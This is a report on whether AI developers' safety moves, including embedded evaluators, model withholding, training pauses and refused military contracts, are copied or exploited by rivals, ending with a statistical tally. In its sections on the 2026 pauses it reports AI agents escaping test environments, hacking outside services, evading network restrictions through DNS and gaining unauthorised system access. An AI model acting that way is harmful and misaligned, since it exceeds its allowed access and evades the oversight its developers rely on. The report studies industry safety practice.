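The accord was a joint scheme, like the carmakers' braking pledge, so it doesn't belong in the count. But it complicates the embedded-evaluator case, because a company that admits outsiders after 29 September may be following the accord rather than Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented its programme as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He reads this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating to the weaker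 of its two promises.

### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, each with a narrower task:

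- **Apollo Research** is looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire** is studying the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

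The terms of three of the five arrangements are public in enough detail to compare.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, as pledged | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Like an employee's | Limited to agreed subjects | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Redactions | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
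| Right to explain redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Further limit on publishing | None announced | No employee's account without OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

The Apollo column draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and on Mowshowitz. The last column draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request.

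Access to staff is a particular weakness. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

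The two companies differ much less on publication. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

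Transluce has one protection that partly makes up for its narrow access. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full report without redactions, and Transluce can take complaints directly to that committee.

Neither company clearly meets the standard that more than 100 researchers and others set out in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They call for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged staff, and for redactions to be time-limited and protect only critical interests such as security and privacy. Anthropic comes closer on access, but its right to redact any non-public information is broader than the letter allows.

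The letter also asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the company. Anthropic's other main partner is the consulting firm Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR is easier to regard as independent. Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is a similar concern because its work will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

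Length is another difference. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, because risks depend on how a company uses its models internally from day to day. Evaluators on a six-week visit can check a set of tests, but they can't see whether the company keeps its promises after they leave. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

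OpenAI has therefore adopted a weaker version of Anthropic's move, so the case counts as partly matched after two months. Nobody forced OpenAI, so the case counts as "no" for "compelled". The window stays open until September 2028, so the outcome could still improve.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI

None of the other four large developers appears to have announced an embedded team by early December 2026. They have offered different amounts of support:

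| Company | Response to the idea | Signed the accord | Embedded team announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Chief executive Satya Nadella posted in support | Not listed | No |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg spoke of several layers of auditing | Yes | No |
| SpaceXAI | Musk wrote "Dario is right" | Yes, as xAI | No |

The AI Evaluator Forum letter cites the posts by Musk, Hassabis and Nadella as calls for embedding evaluators. This overstates at least Musk's post, a three-word endorsement of an essay with many proposals. Under the counting rules, an endorsement is not a comparable move. Counted by pairs, one of Anthropic's five main rivals has followed so far.

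Less than three months is a short time, though, and Anthropic itself took a month to give METR access. Google seems most likely to do the same next, since Hassabis has proposed an industry body. If Google and OpenAI both offered access on Anthropic's terms, the move would probably count as matched.

### Whether recruits make rivals copy good practice

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes competition for staff spreads good practice. He says many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

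Recruitment can spread cheap practices far more easily than expensive ones. If a practice costs a rival $20 million a year and each researcher it fails to hire costs it $2 million, the rival gains by adopting the practice if doing so wins back more than ten researchers a year. A delay that costs $1 billion would have to win back more than 500 researchers.

That prediction fits what rivals have copied. They adopted frameworks and biological classifiers, which Anthropic could maintain without rivals doing the same, but much less of what Anthropic itself found too burdensome. The prediction also fits OpenAI's version of embedded evaluation. A job candidate can easily find out whether a company has outside evaluators, but few will compare the clauses on redaction. If candidates favor companies for having a practice in name, rivals have little reason to copy its more demanding details.

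But other explanations predict the same pattern. Governments and journalists also notice names more readily than clauses, and any company prefers less expensive measures. Timing could help to separate the explanations. Altman answered Amodei within hours, long before any candidate could have turned down OpenAI over embedded evaluators. OpenAI took three months to publish its framework, so recruitment may have played a part, but so may the British summit, which took place during those months.

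The only direct evidence for the claim is Amodei's account. He names no practice, rival or date, and as Anthropic's chief executive he has an interest in believing that its example works. He would also be more likely to remember practices that spread than ones that didn't. A better test would follow candidates with offers from two companies, record the reasons they gave for their choice, and check whether the rejected company changed its practice sooner than companies that had heard no such complaint.

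AI company employees' petition for a slowdown shows that they care about safety, so the mechanism is plausible and probably has some effect. Amodei himself says that it works best for the leading company, and that competition pulling the other way is "very real". On current evidence, it gives reason to expect little more than a partial match for a practice that is visible and easy to adopt.

### How much companies do after they sign

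| Move by Anthropic | Rivals' response | Outcome | Exploited | Compelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, September 2023 | OpenAI after 3 months, Google DeepMind after 8, others by February 2025 | Matched | No | No |
| Biological safeguards, May 2025 | OpenAI and Google within 3 months | Probably matched | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | OpenAI after 2 months, on narrower terms | Partly matched so far | No sign yet | No |

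These outcomes record only what companies adopted. *Lab Behavior & Industry* summarises a 2025 audit of how well companies carried out the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. All 16 companies in the audit had signed, but their average score was 53 percent.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies that scored zero |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | 71% | 2 of 16 |
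| Red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 62% | 3 of 16 |
| Watermarking AI-generated content | 48% | 6 of 16 |
| Letting outsiders report faults | 34% | 8 of 16 |
| Securing model weights | 17% | 11 of 16 |

The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69 percent, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. The later signers may have cared more about the reputation than about doing what they promised, a problem Lenox described in industry codes. But the September group included firms such as Salesforce and Palantir, which were not competing to build the most capable models, so some of the commitments suited them less well.

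The auditors scored what companies had disclosed. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it could score zero, so 17 percent probably understates how secure the weights were. The low score still means a rival or regulator could not have confirmed that most companies were keeping that promise.

No audit of the same breadth seems to cover 2026. METR's work at Anthropic is more detailed but covers only one company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low. But it said those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A published framework can't provide this kind of judgement, because the company that sets the threshold also decides whether a model has reached it.

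OpenAI's assessors could similarly check how well its models behave and how well it monitors them. None of the four agreements is mainly about the security of model weights, the area in which the 16 companies scored worst.

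## AI companies: withheld models, training pauses and refused contracts

An AI company that withholds a model, pauses a training run or refuses a contract gives up sales or time, and its rivals may be able to take advantage. It gives up far more than it would by publishing a policy, so these moves are a harder test of whether rivals will follow. AI companies have made at least eight such moves since 2018.

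### GPT-2 and DALL-E 2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text fluently. The company published only the smallest of four versions, fearing that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released bigger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 5 November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

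Others published their models sooner. Two recent graduates of Brown University released a copy of about the same size in August, which cost an estimated $50,000 in computing. Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September, and Google published one with 11 billion parameters in October. But Google withheld its chatbot Meena in January 2020, citing safety and bias, and a month later Microsoft gave only a small group of academics access to its Turing-NLG model.

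The case counts as partly matched because some leading laboratories withheld models within two years while publishing others. OpenAI's example may have made withholding more respectable. But large language models were becoming commercially valuable by 2020, which gave companies a reason to keep them private whether or not they were dangerous.

DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, had a similar history but faced stronger competition. OpenAI announced it on 6 April 2022 and admitted people slowly from a waiting list while it tested its filters. In May Google described a comparable model, Imagen, and declined to release it because of possible misuse and social bias. Midjourney opened its image generator to the public in July. On 22 August Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run with the safety filter switched off.

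OpenAI ended its waiting list on 28 September, 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release. Stable Diffusion can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI credited better safeguards and had already begun inviting a million people in July. But a waiting list doesn't protect people from a type of image that anyone can make elsewhere for free, and it sends impatient customers to competitors. The case counts as partly matched because of Google, and as a "yes" for exploitation because Midjourney and Stability AI expanded among the users OpenAI was keeping out.

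### The watermark OpenAI kept back

OpenAI also developed a way to watermark ChatGPT's text. The method slightly changes how the model picks its words, which leaves a hidden pattern that software can detect. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9 percent effective on long enough passages.

One reason for the delay was a survey in which nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI added a watermark and a rival did not. People often don't do what they tell surveys they will do, so the figure probably overstates the drop in use. OpenAI also objected that users could remove the watermark by running the text through another model, and that the tool might stigmatise people who use ChatGPT because English is not their first language.

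Google acted alone and began watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot in May 2024. In a test on about 20 million responses, users rated watermarked and ordinary answers equally highly. The test showed that the watermark did not make the writing worse, but it did not measure whether students would leave a chatbot that could reveal they had used it. This report does not count the case because OpenAI never released its watermark and so made no safety move. OpenAI held back partly because it expected a rival not to follow, although at least one large rival was willing to act.

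### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026). The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations so they could fix their systems first.

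OpenAI disagreed with this approach. Its cybersecurity action plan favoured broad access with clear rules, and rejected both unrestricted release and confining such abilities to "a small number of selected organizations".

The US government then intervened, which makes it harder to tell which decisions were the companies' own. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the Commerce Department had used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, so that restriction is poor evidence that OpenAI was following Anthropic.

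OpenAI's handling of its next large model, Astra, is better evidence. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework, and that it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company informed the administration voluntarily. Fortune (2026) describes Astra as the first model that OpenAI rated critical for cybersecurity risk.

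OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after that announcement. Anthropic had released a safer version of Mythos in June, but in August it was still limiting access to the version without cyber safeguards. OpenAI's delay was a weaker step than Anthropic's, so the case counts as partly matched so far. The window stays open until April 2028. The case counts as a "no" for compelled because of Astra, though GPT-5.6 alone would have made it a "yes". There is no clear sign that anyone exploited the restriction.

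### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting that work resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold with no restart date, and many tasks involving Astra had to wait for more secure systems. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had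 paused any development over safety.

The new monitoring may be a bigger burden than the two-week pause, in which case a rival that copied only the pause would avoid most of the burden. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, a company that monitored everything could run its models about 17 percent less (1 − 1/1.2), which over a year is equivalent to losing two months.

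Anthropic responded on 14 August that the safeguards in its risk report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, for several weeks. Most had resumed by then, but some were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

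OpenAI's announcement probably did not cause Anthropic's pause. Anthropic described the pause as one of the changes it had made over the past month, after its own models gained access to real computer systems without permission. Much of the pause must therefore have come before or alongside OpenAI's statement. OpenAI did influence Anthropic earlier and less directly. As with drugs that share a target, a problem in one company's product suggested that a competitor's might have it too. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to look for similar incidents, and it found three.

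The employees' petition for a slowdown was another cause of both companies' moves. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both companies endorsed the petition within hours. OpenAI may also have worried about losing staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

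The August slowdown counts as partly matched because Anthropic paused a narrower set of work and no other main rival appears to have announced a pause. Common causes probably explain most of that match.

### The halt in September

The second pause began with a smaller incident. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to look up information tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. It then got past the network restrictions through DNS, the system that turns web addresses into numerical ones, and contacted a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, says OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and alerted human reviewers three minutes later.

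OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that it had halted training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models. ChatGPT and the service it sells to developers kept running. The company said it would abandon the training run involved and start a new one, and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that, hours before the halt, OpenAI had also said it was reviewing cases in which its agents acted in unexpected ways on federal websites.

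OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after setting teams of agents to break out of its test environments and fixing the flaws they found. It did not announce the restart until 23 October (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). For three weeks, a competitor that had paused in sympathy would not have known from OpenAI that training had resumed.

Neither of OpenAI's pauses depended on what rivals did. Altman said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

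### Anthropic's delay, and how the pauses compare

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said the company wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to safety work.

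| | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber abilities |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Unauthorised access by its own models |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models | 6 to 11 days | Escape through DNS |
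| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, with no particular incident |

The November delay is the longest of the four with a stated length, and the only one that did not follow an accident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's closest American rival and a quarter of a six-month lead over Chinese developers.

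Under the counting rules, Anthropic's delay also means that OpenAI's September halt counts as partly matched so far, although nothing indicates that one caused the other. Anthropic's delay had been public for only five days by 5 December and had not yet been matched.

### What rivals did in the meantime

Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the main Chinese developers do not appear to have announced any training pauses during these months. It is much harder to tell whether they sped up, because companies rarely publish the dates of their training runs, and a model released during a rival's two-week pause must have been in preparation long before it. The marks for exploitation are therefore the weaker "no sign" rather than "no".

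Companies kept releasing models. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after disclosing its August pause. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by 19 November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google had two new models called Hydrogen and Neon.

Unhappy customers may have been a more immediate threat than competitors' training runs. The pledges to slow down unsettled some startups that buy from Anthropic and OpenAI, judging by the title of Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. A startup that builds its product on one company's models has reason to want the next model on time.

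### After the endorsements of 12 September

Between the two OpenAI pauses, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

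The endorsements don't count as safety moves, but they imply a prediction that people could check by December, in at least three ways:

- **Releases** did not slow visibly. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in eleven weeks at most.
- **Research** may have sped up. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated development at Anthropic, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI.
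- **Training** did slow at two of the four companies. OpenAI stopped for between 6 and 11 days, and Anthropic postponed a run by at least six weeks.

The lack of a gap in releases is weaker evidence against the leaders than it looks. Companies had probably done much of the training for November's models before September, so a slowdown that began in the autumn might not affect releases until 2027. Development might also have been faster without the pledges.

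But the evidence for a slowdown is thin too. Anthropic measured its delay against a schedule that outsiders never saw, and any company could describe a January start as a delay from November. Anthropic's claim that it moved more than 100 people is easier to believe because its staff would notice if it were false. Embedded evaluators could check both claims. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

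Governments put little pressure on the other companies to join in. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause", reasoning that China would not. After meeting President Xi Jinping in September, Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers but said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Berkowitz saw no comparable change of heart in China.

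Anthropic's incentives are also mixed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company went public on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the delay, and raised $81 billion. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that by competing for the lead to set an example, Anthropic leads others to copy its speed as well as its precautions. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not, or has little choice.

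### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google had a contract to work on it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter objecting to "the business of war", and some resigned. On 1 June that year Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

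No main rival did the same. Microsoft and Amazon said publicly in October 2018 that they would keep working with the military. Palantir took over much of Maven, and the weapons company Anduril also won a contract. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and raised the ceiling a year later to nearly $1.3 billion.

No competitor matched Google's refusal within the two-year window, and competitors clearly exploited it. Close to 100 percent of the work Google gave up probably went to other suppliers, because the Pentagon still wanted the software and several other companies could build it. The refusal may have delayed the programme a little, and it kept some employees from leaving Google. Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025, long after the two-year window.

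### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's Claude became the first leading AI model authorised for the government's classified networks, according to Fudan University. Anthropic prohibited the government from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose and gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. Amodei refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems.

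| Company | What it accepted |
|---|---|
| xAI | Any lawful use on classified systems, agreed shortly before the deadline |
| OpenAI | Any lawful use, with stated limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, announced within hours of Anthropic's exclusion |
| Google | Any lawful use on classified systems, according to news reports in April |

OpenAI said that its contract protected the same principles as Anthropic's limits, and it asked the Pentagon to offer those terms to every company. It later strengthened the wording on surveillance, and Altman conceded that the hurried deal had looked opportunistic. The case is better classed as not matched yet, with the window open until February 2028, because OpenAI's limits relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change. Someone who accepts the limits as stated could call the case partly matched, as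 with Google's restrictions on political ads.

This case counts as exploitation because OpenAI expanded into classified work just as Anthropic lost it. Anthropic did gain customers among the public, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart that weekend. But those customers could not replace the business with military contractors that the designation could also cost Anthropic.

The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October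 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The penalty makes this an unusual test of how rivals behave. In most earlier cases, regulators and customers pushed other firms towards caution. Here the largest customer punished the first company to refuse, so any company that followed could expect to lose much more than one contract. OpenAI, Google and xAI might have been less willing to accept the terms if refusing had meant losing only the sale.

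### Where rivals could collect what the company gave up

| Move | Rivals' response | Outcome | Exploited | Compelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google leaves Maven, 2018 | Palantir, Anduril and others took military work | Unanswered | Yes | No |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-2, 2019 | Google and Microsoft withheld some models, others published | Partly matched | No | No |
| OpenAI limits DALL-E 2, 2022 | Google withheld Imagen, smaller firms opened theirs | Partly matched | Yes | No |
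| Anthropic refuses Pentagon terms, February 2026 | OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted | Not matched yet | Yes | No |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | OpenAI delayed Astra | Partly matched so far | No clear sign | No |
| OpenAI slows training, August 2026 | Anthropic paused some training | Partly matched | No sign | No |
| OpenAI halts training, September 2026 | Anthropic delayed pretraining | Partly matched so far | No sign | No |
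| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | None in the first five days | Not matched yet | Too early | No |

Rivals took advantage of a safety move when it left customers they could serve immediately, such as the Pentagon, which still wanted software, and people on the DALL-E 2 waiting list, who still wanted pictures. A training pause leaves no such customers because the company keeps selling its existing models. Rivals gain only time, which they do by continuing their work as before. The 2026 pauses were short enough that OpenAI and Anthropic may have lost little ground, so these pauses are weak evidence of what would happen if a company stopped training for six months.

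## An estimate of how often moves go unanswered

The first 17 rows of the table list the moves that meet the counting rules and have passed their two-year deadline. Next come seven AI moves whose deadlines have not passed, then four cases that don't qualify. Rivals still have more than a year to answer each of the AI moves of 2026, so it is too early to count those. "No sign" means that nothing suggests a main rival took advantage, though it is possible that nobody has looked closely.

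| Move | Year | Industry | Outcome | Exploited | Compelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's safety package | 1956 | Cars | Partly matched | No sign | No |
| SC Johnson drops CFCs | 1975 | Consumer goods | At least partly matched | No sign | No |
| DuPont gives up CFCs | 1988 | Chemicals | Partly matched | No sign | No |
| 3M leaves PFOS and PFOA | 2000 | Chemicals | Unanswered | Yes | Yes, loosely |
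| Bayer withdraws Baycol | 2001 | Drugs | Unanswered | Yes, weakly | No |
| Merck withdraws Vioxx | 2004 | Drugs | Unanswered | Unknown | Yes |
| CVS stops selling tobacco | 2014 | Retail | Unanswered | No | No |
| Google leaves Project Maven | 2018 | AI | Unanswered | Yes | No |
| Lowe's drops paint strippers | 2018 | Retail | Matched | No sign | No |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-2 | 2019 | AI | Partly matched | No | No |
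| Sandoz recalls ranitidine | 2019 | Drugs | Matched | No sign | No |
| Twitter bans political ads | 2019 | Digital | Partly matched | No sign | No |
| IBM leaves facial recognition | 2020 | Digital | Partly matched | No | No |
| Volvo caps its cars' speed | 2020 | Cars | Partly matched at most | No sign | No |
| OpenAI limits DALL-E 2 | 2022 | AI | Partly matched | Yes | No |
| 3M leaves all PFAS | 2022 | Chemicals | Unanswered, provisionally | Unknown | No |
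| Anthropic's safety framework | 2023 | AI | Matched | No | No |
| Anthropic's biological safeguards | 2025 | AI | Probably matched | No | No |
| Anthropic refuses Pentagon terms | 2026 | AI | Not matched yet | Yes | No |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | 2026 | AI | Partly matched so far | No clear sign | No |
| OpenAI slows training | 2026 | AI | Partly matched so far | No sign | No |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | 2026 | AI | Partly matched so far | No sign yet | No |
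| OpenAI halts training | 2026 | AI | Partly matched so far | No sign | No |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | 2026 | AI | Not matched yet | Too early | No |
| Volvo's three-point belt | 1959 | Cars | Unclear | No sign | Yes, in the US |
| Tylenol packaging (came after the rule) | 1982 | Drugs | Unanswered | No sign | Yes |
| SawStop (not a safety move) | 2004 | Tools | Unanswered | No sign | No |
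| Corteva's exit (not a safety move) | 2020 | Chemicals | Partly matched | Yes, weakly | Yes, for a time |

The first 17 rows give this tally:

| | All 17 moves | 13 outside AI | 4 in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered | 6 (35%) | 5 (38%) | 1 (25%) |
| Partly matched | 8 (47%) | 6 (46%) | 2 (50%) |
| Matched | 3 (18%) | 2 (15%) | 1 (25%) |
| Exploited | 4 (24%) | 2 (15%) | 2 (50%) |

At least one main rival followed in about two-thirds of the cases, but rivals holding half of the remaining market followed in fewer than one in five. The worst case in the race argument, in which someone exploits a move that no one follows, happened three times (after 3M's first exit, Baycol and Maven). Two more moves went unanswered, but there isn't enough evidence to say whether anyone exploited them.

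The AI column leaves out seven of the eleven AI moves because counting them now would make the unanswered share too low. We can record an answer as soon as a rival follows, but confirming that nobody answered takes two years, so the only recent moves we could count now are those that rivals have already answered. For the same reason, the column leaves out Anthropic's biological safeguards for now, although their outcome is unlikely to change.

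Counting all eleven moves, rivals have so far left three unanswered, or 27 percent. They could still answer two of those, the Pentagon refusal and the pretraining delay, so the final figure will be between 9 and 27 percent. But Anthropic and OpenAI made ten of the eleven moves, six of them in 2026, so these cases mostly show how two companies behaved in one unusual year.

### How wide the uncertainty is

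With 17 cases, a few different outcomes would change the result a lot. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true share, treating the cases as random draws from a larger population. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula that we can write as

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share in the sample, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With 6 unanswered moves out of 17, p is 0.353, and the formula becomes

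(0.353 + 0.113 ± 1.96 × √(0.0134 + 0.0033)) / 1.226 = 0.380 ± 0.207

The interval therefore runs from 17 to 59 percent. With only 17 cases, we can't tell whether rivals ignore about one safety move in six or more than half of them. The interval for exploitation runs from 10 to 47 percent.

The simpler formula that many textbooks teach, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, calculated how often each type of interval would contain the true share, averaged over all possible shares. With 15 cases, the simple 95 percent interval contained it only 82 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the Wilson interval. Even with five cases, the Wilson interval's average was 95.5 percent. The Wilson interval works roughly as if we had added two unanswered moves and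 two answered ones to the sample, which pulls the estimate towards one half when the sample is small.

The interval is still too narrow because the cases are not independent. 3M and OpenAI each made two of the 17 moves, and Google appears as a rival in several others. If the 17 cases held only as much information as 12 independent ones, the interval would widen to between 15 and 63 percent.

### How the result shifts

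Some of the uncertainty comes from decisions about which cases to include and how to classify them.

| Which cases count | Unanswered | Share | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 6 of 17 | 35% | 17–59% |
| Outside AI | 5 of 13 | 38% | 18–64% |
| AI only | 1 of 4 | 25% | 5–70% |
| Without compelled cases | 4 of 15 | 27% | 11–52% |
| Without common-cause cases | 5 of 9 | 56% | 27–81% |
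| Without either | 3 of 7 | 43% | 16–75% |
| With the four cases that don't qualify | 8 of 21 | 38% | 21–59% |
| Stricter view of what counts as an answer | 9 of 17 | 53% | 31–74% |

Dropping the compelled cases removes 3M's first exit and Vioxx. This lowers the unanswered share almost automatically, since rivals who changed only under compulsion had not answered voluntarily. The case for dropping Vioxx is stronger than the case for dropping 3M, because the FDA stepped in about six months after Merck's withdrawal, before Pfizer had the full two years to decide for itself. DuPont had already had its two years when the EPA intervened. If only Vioxx were dropped, the share would be 31 percent.

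Common causes make a much bigger difference. Eight of the 17 moves came when an obvious outside pressure was pushing several firms the same way: Ford's package, SC Johnson's and DuPont's CFC decisions, the Lowe's withdrawal, ranitidine, IBM's exit, 3M's second exit and Anthropic's framework. Rivals left one of those eight unanswered, compared with five of the other nine. All three moves that rivals fully matched were among the eight.

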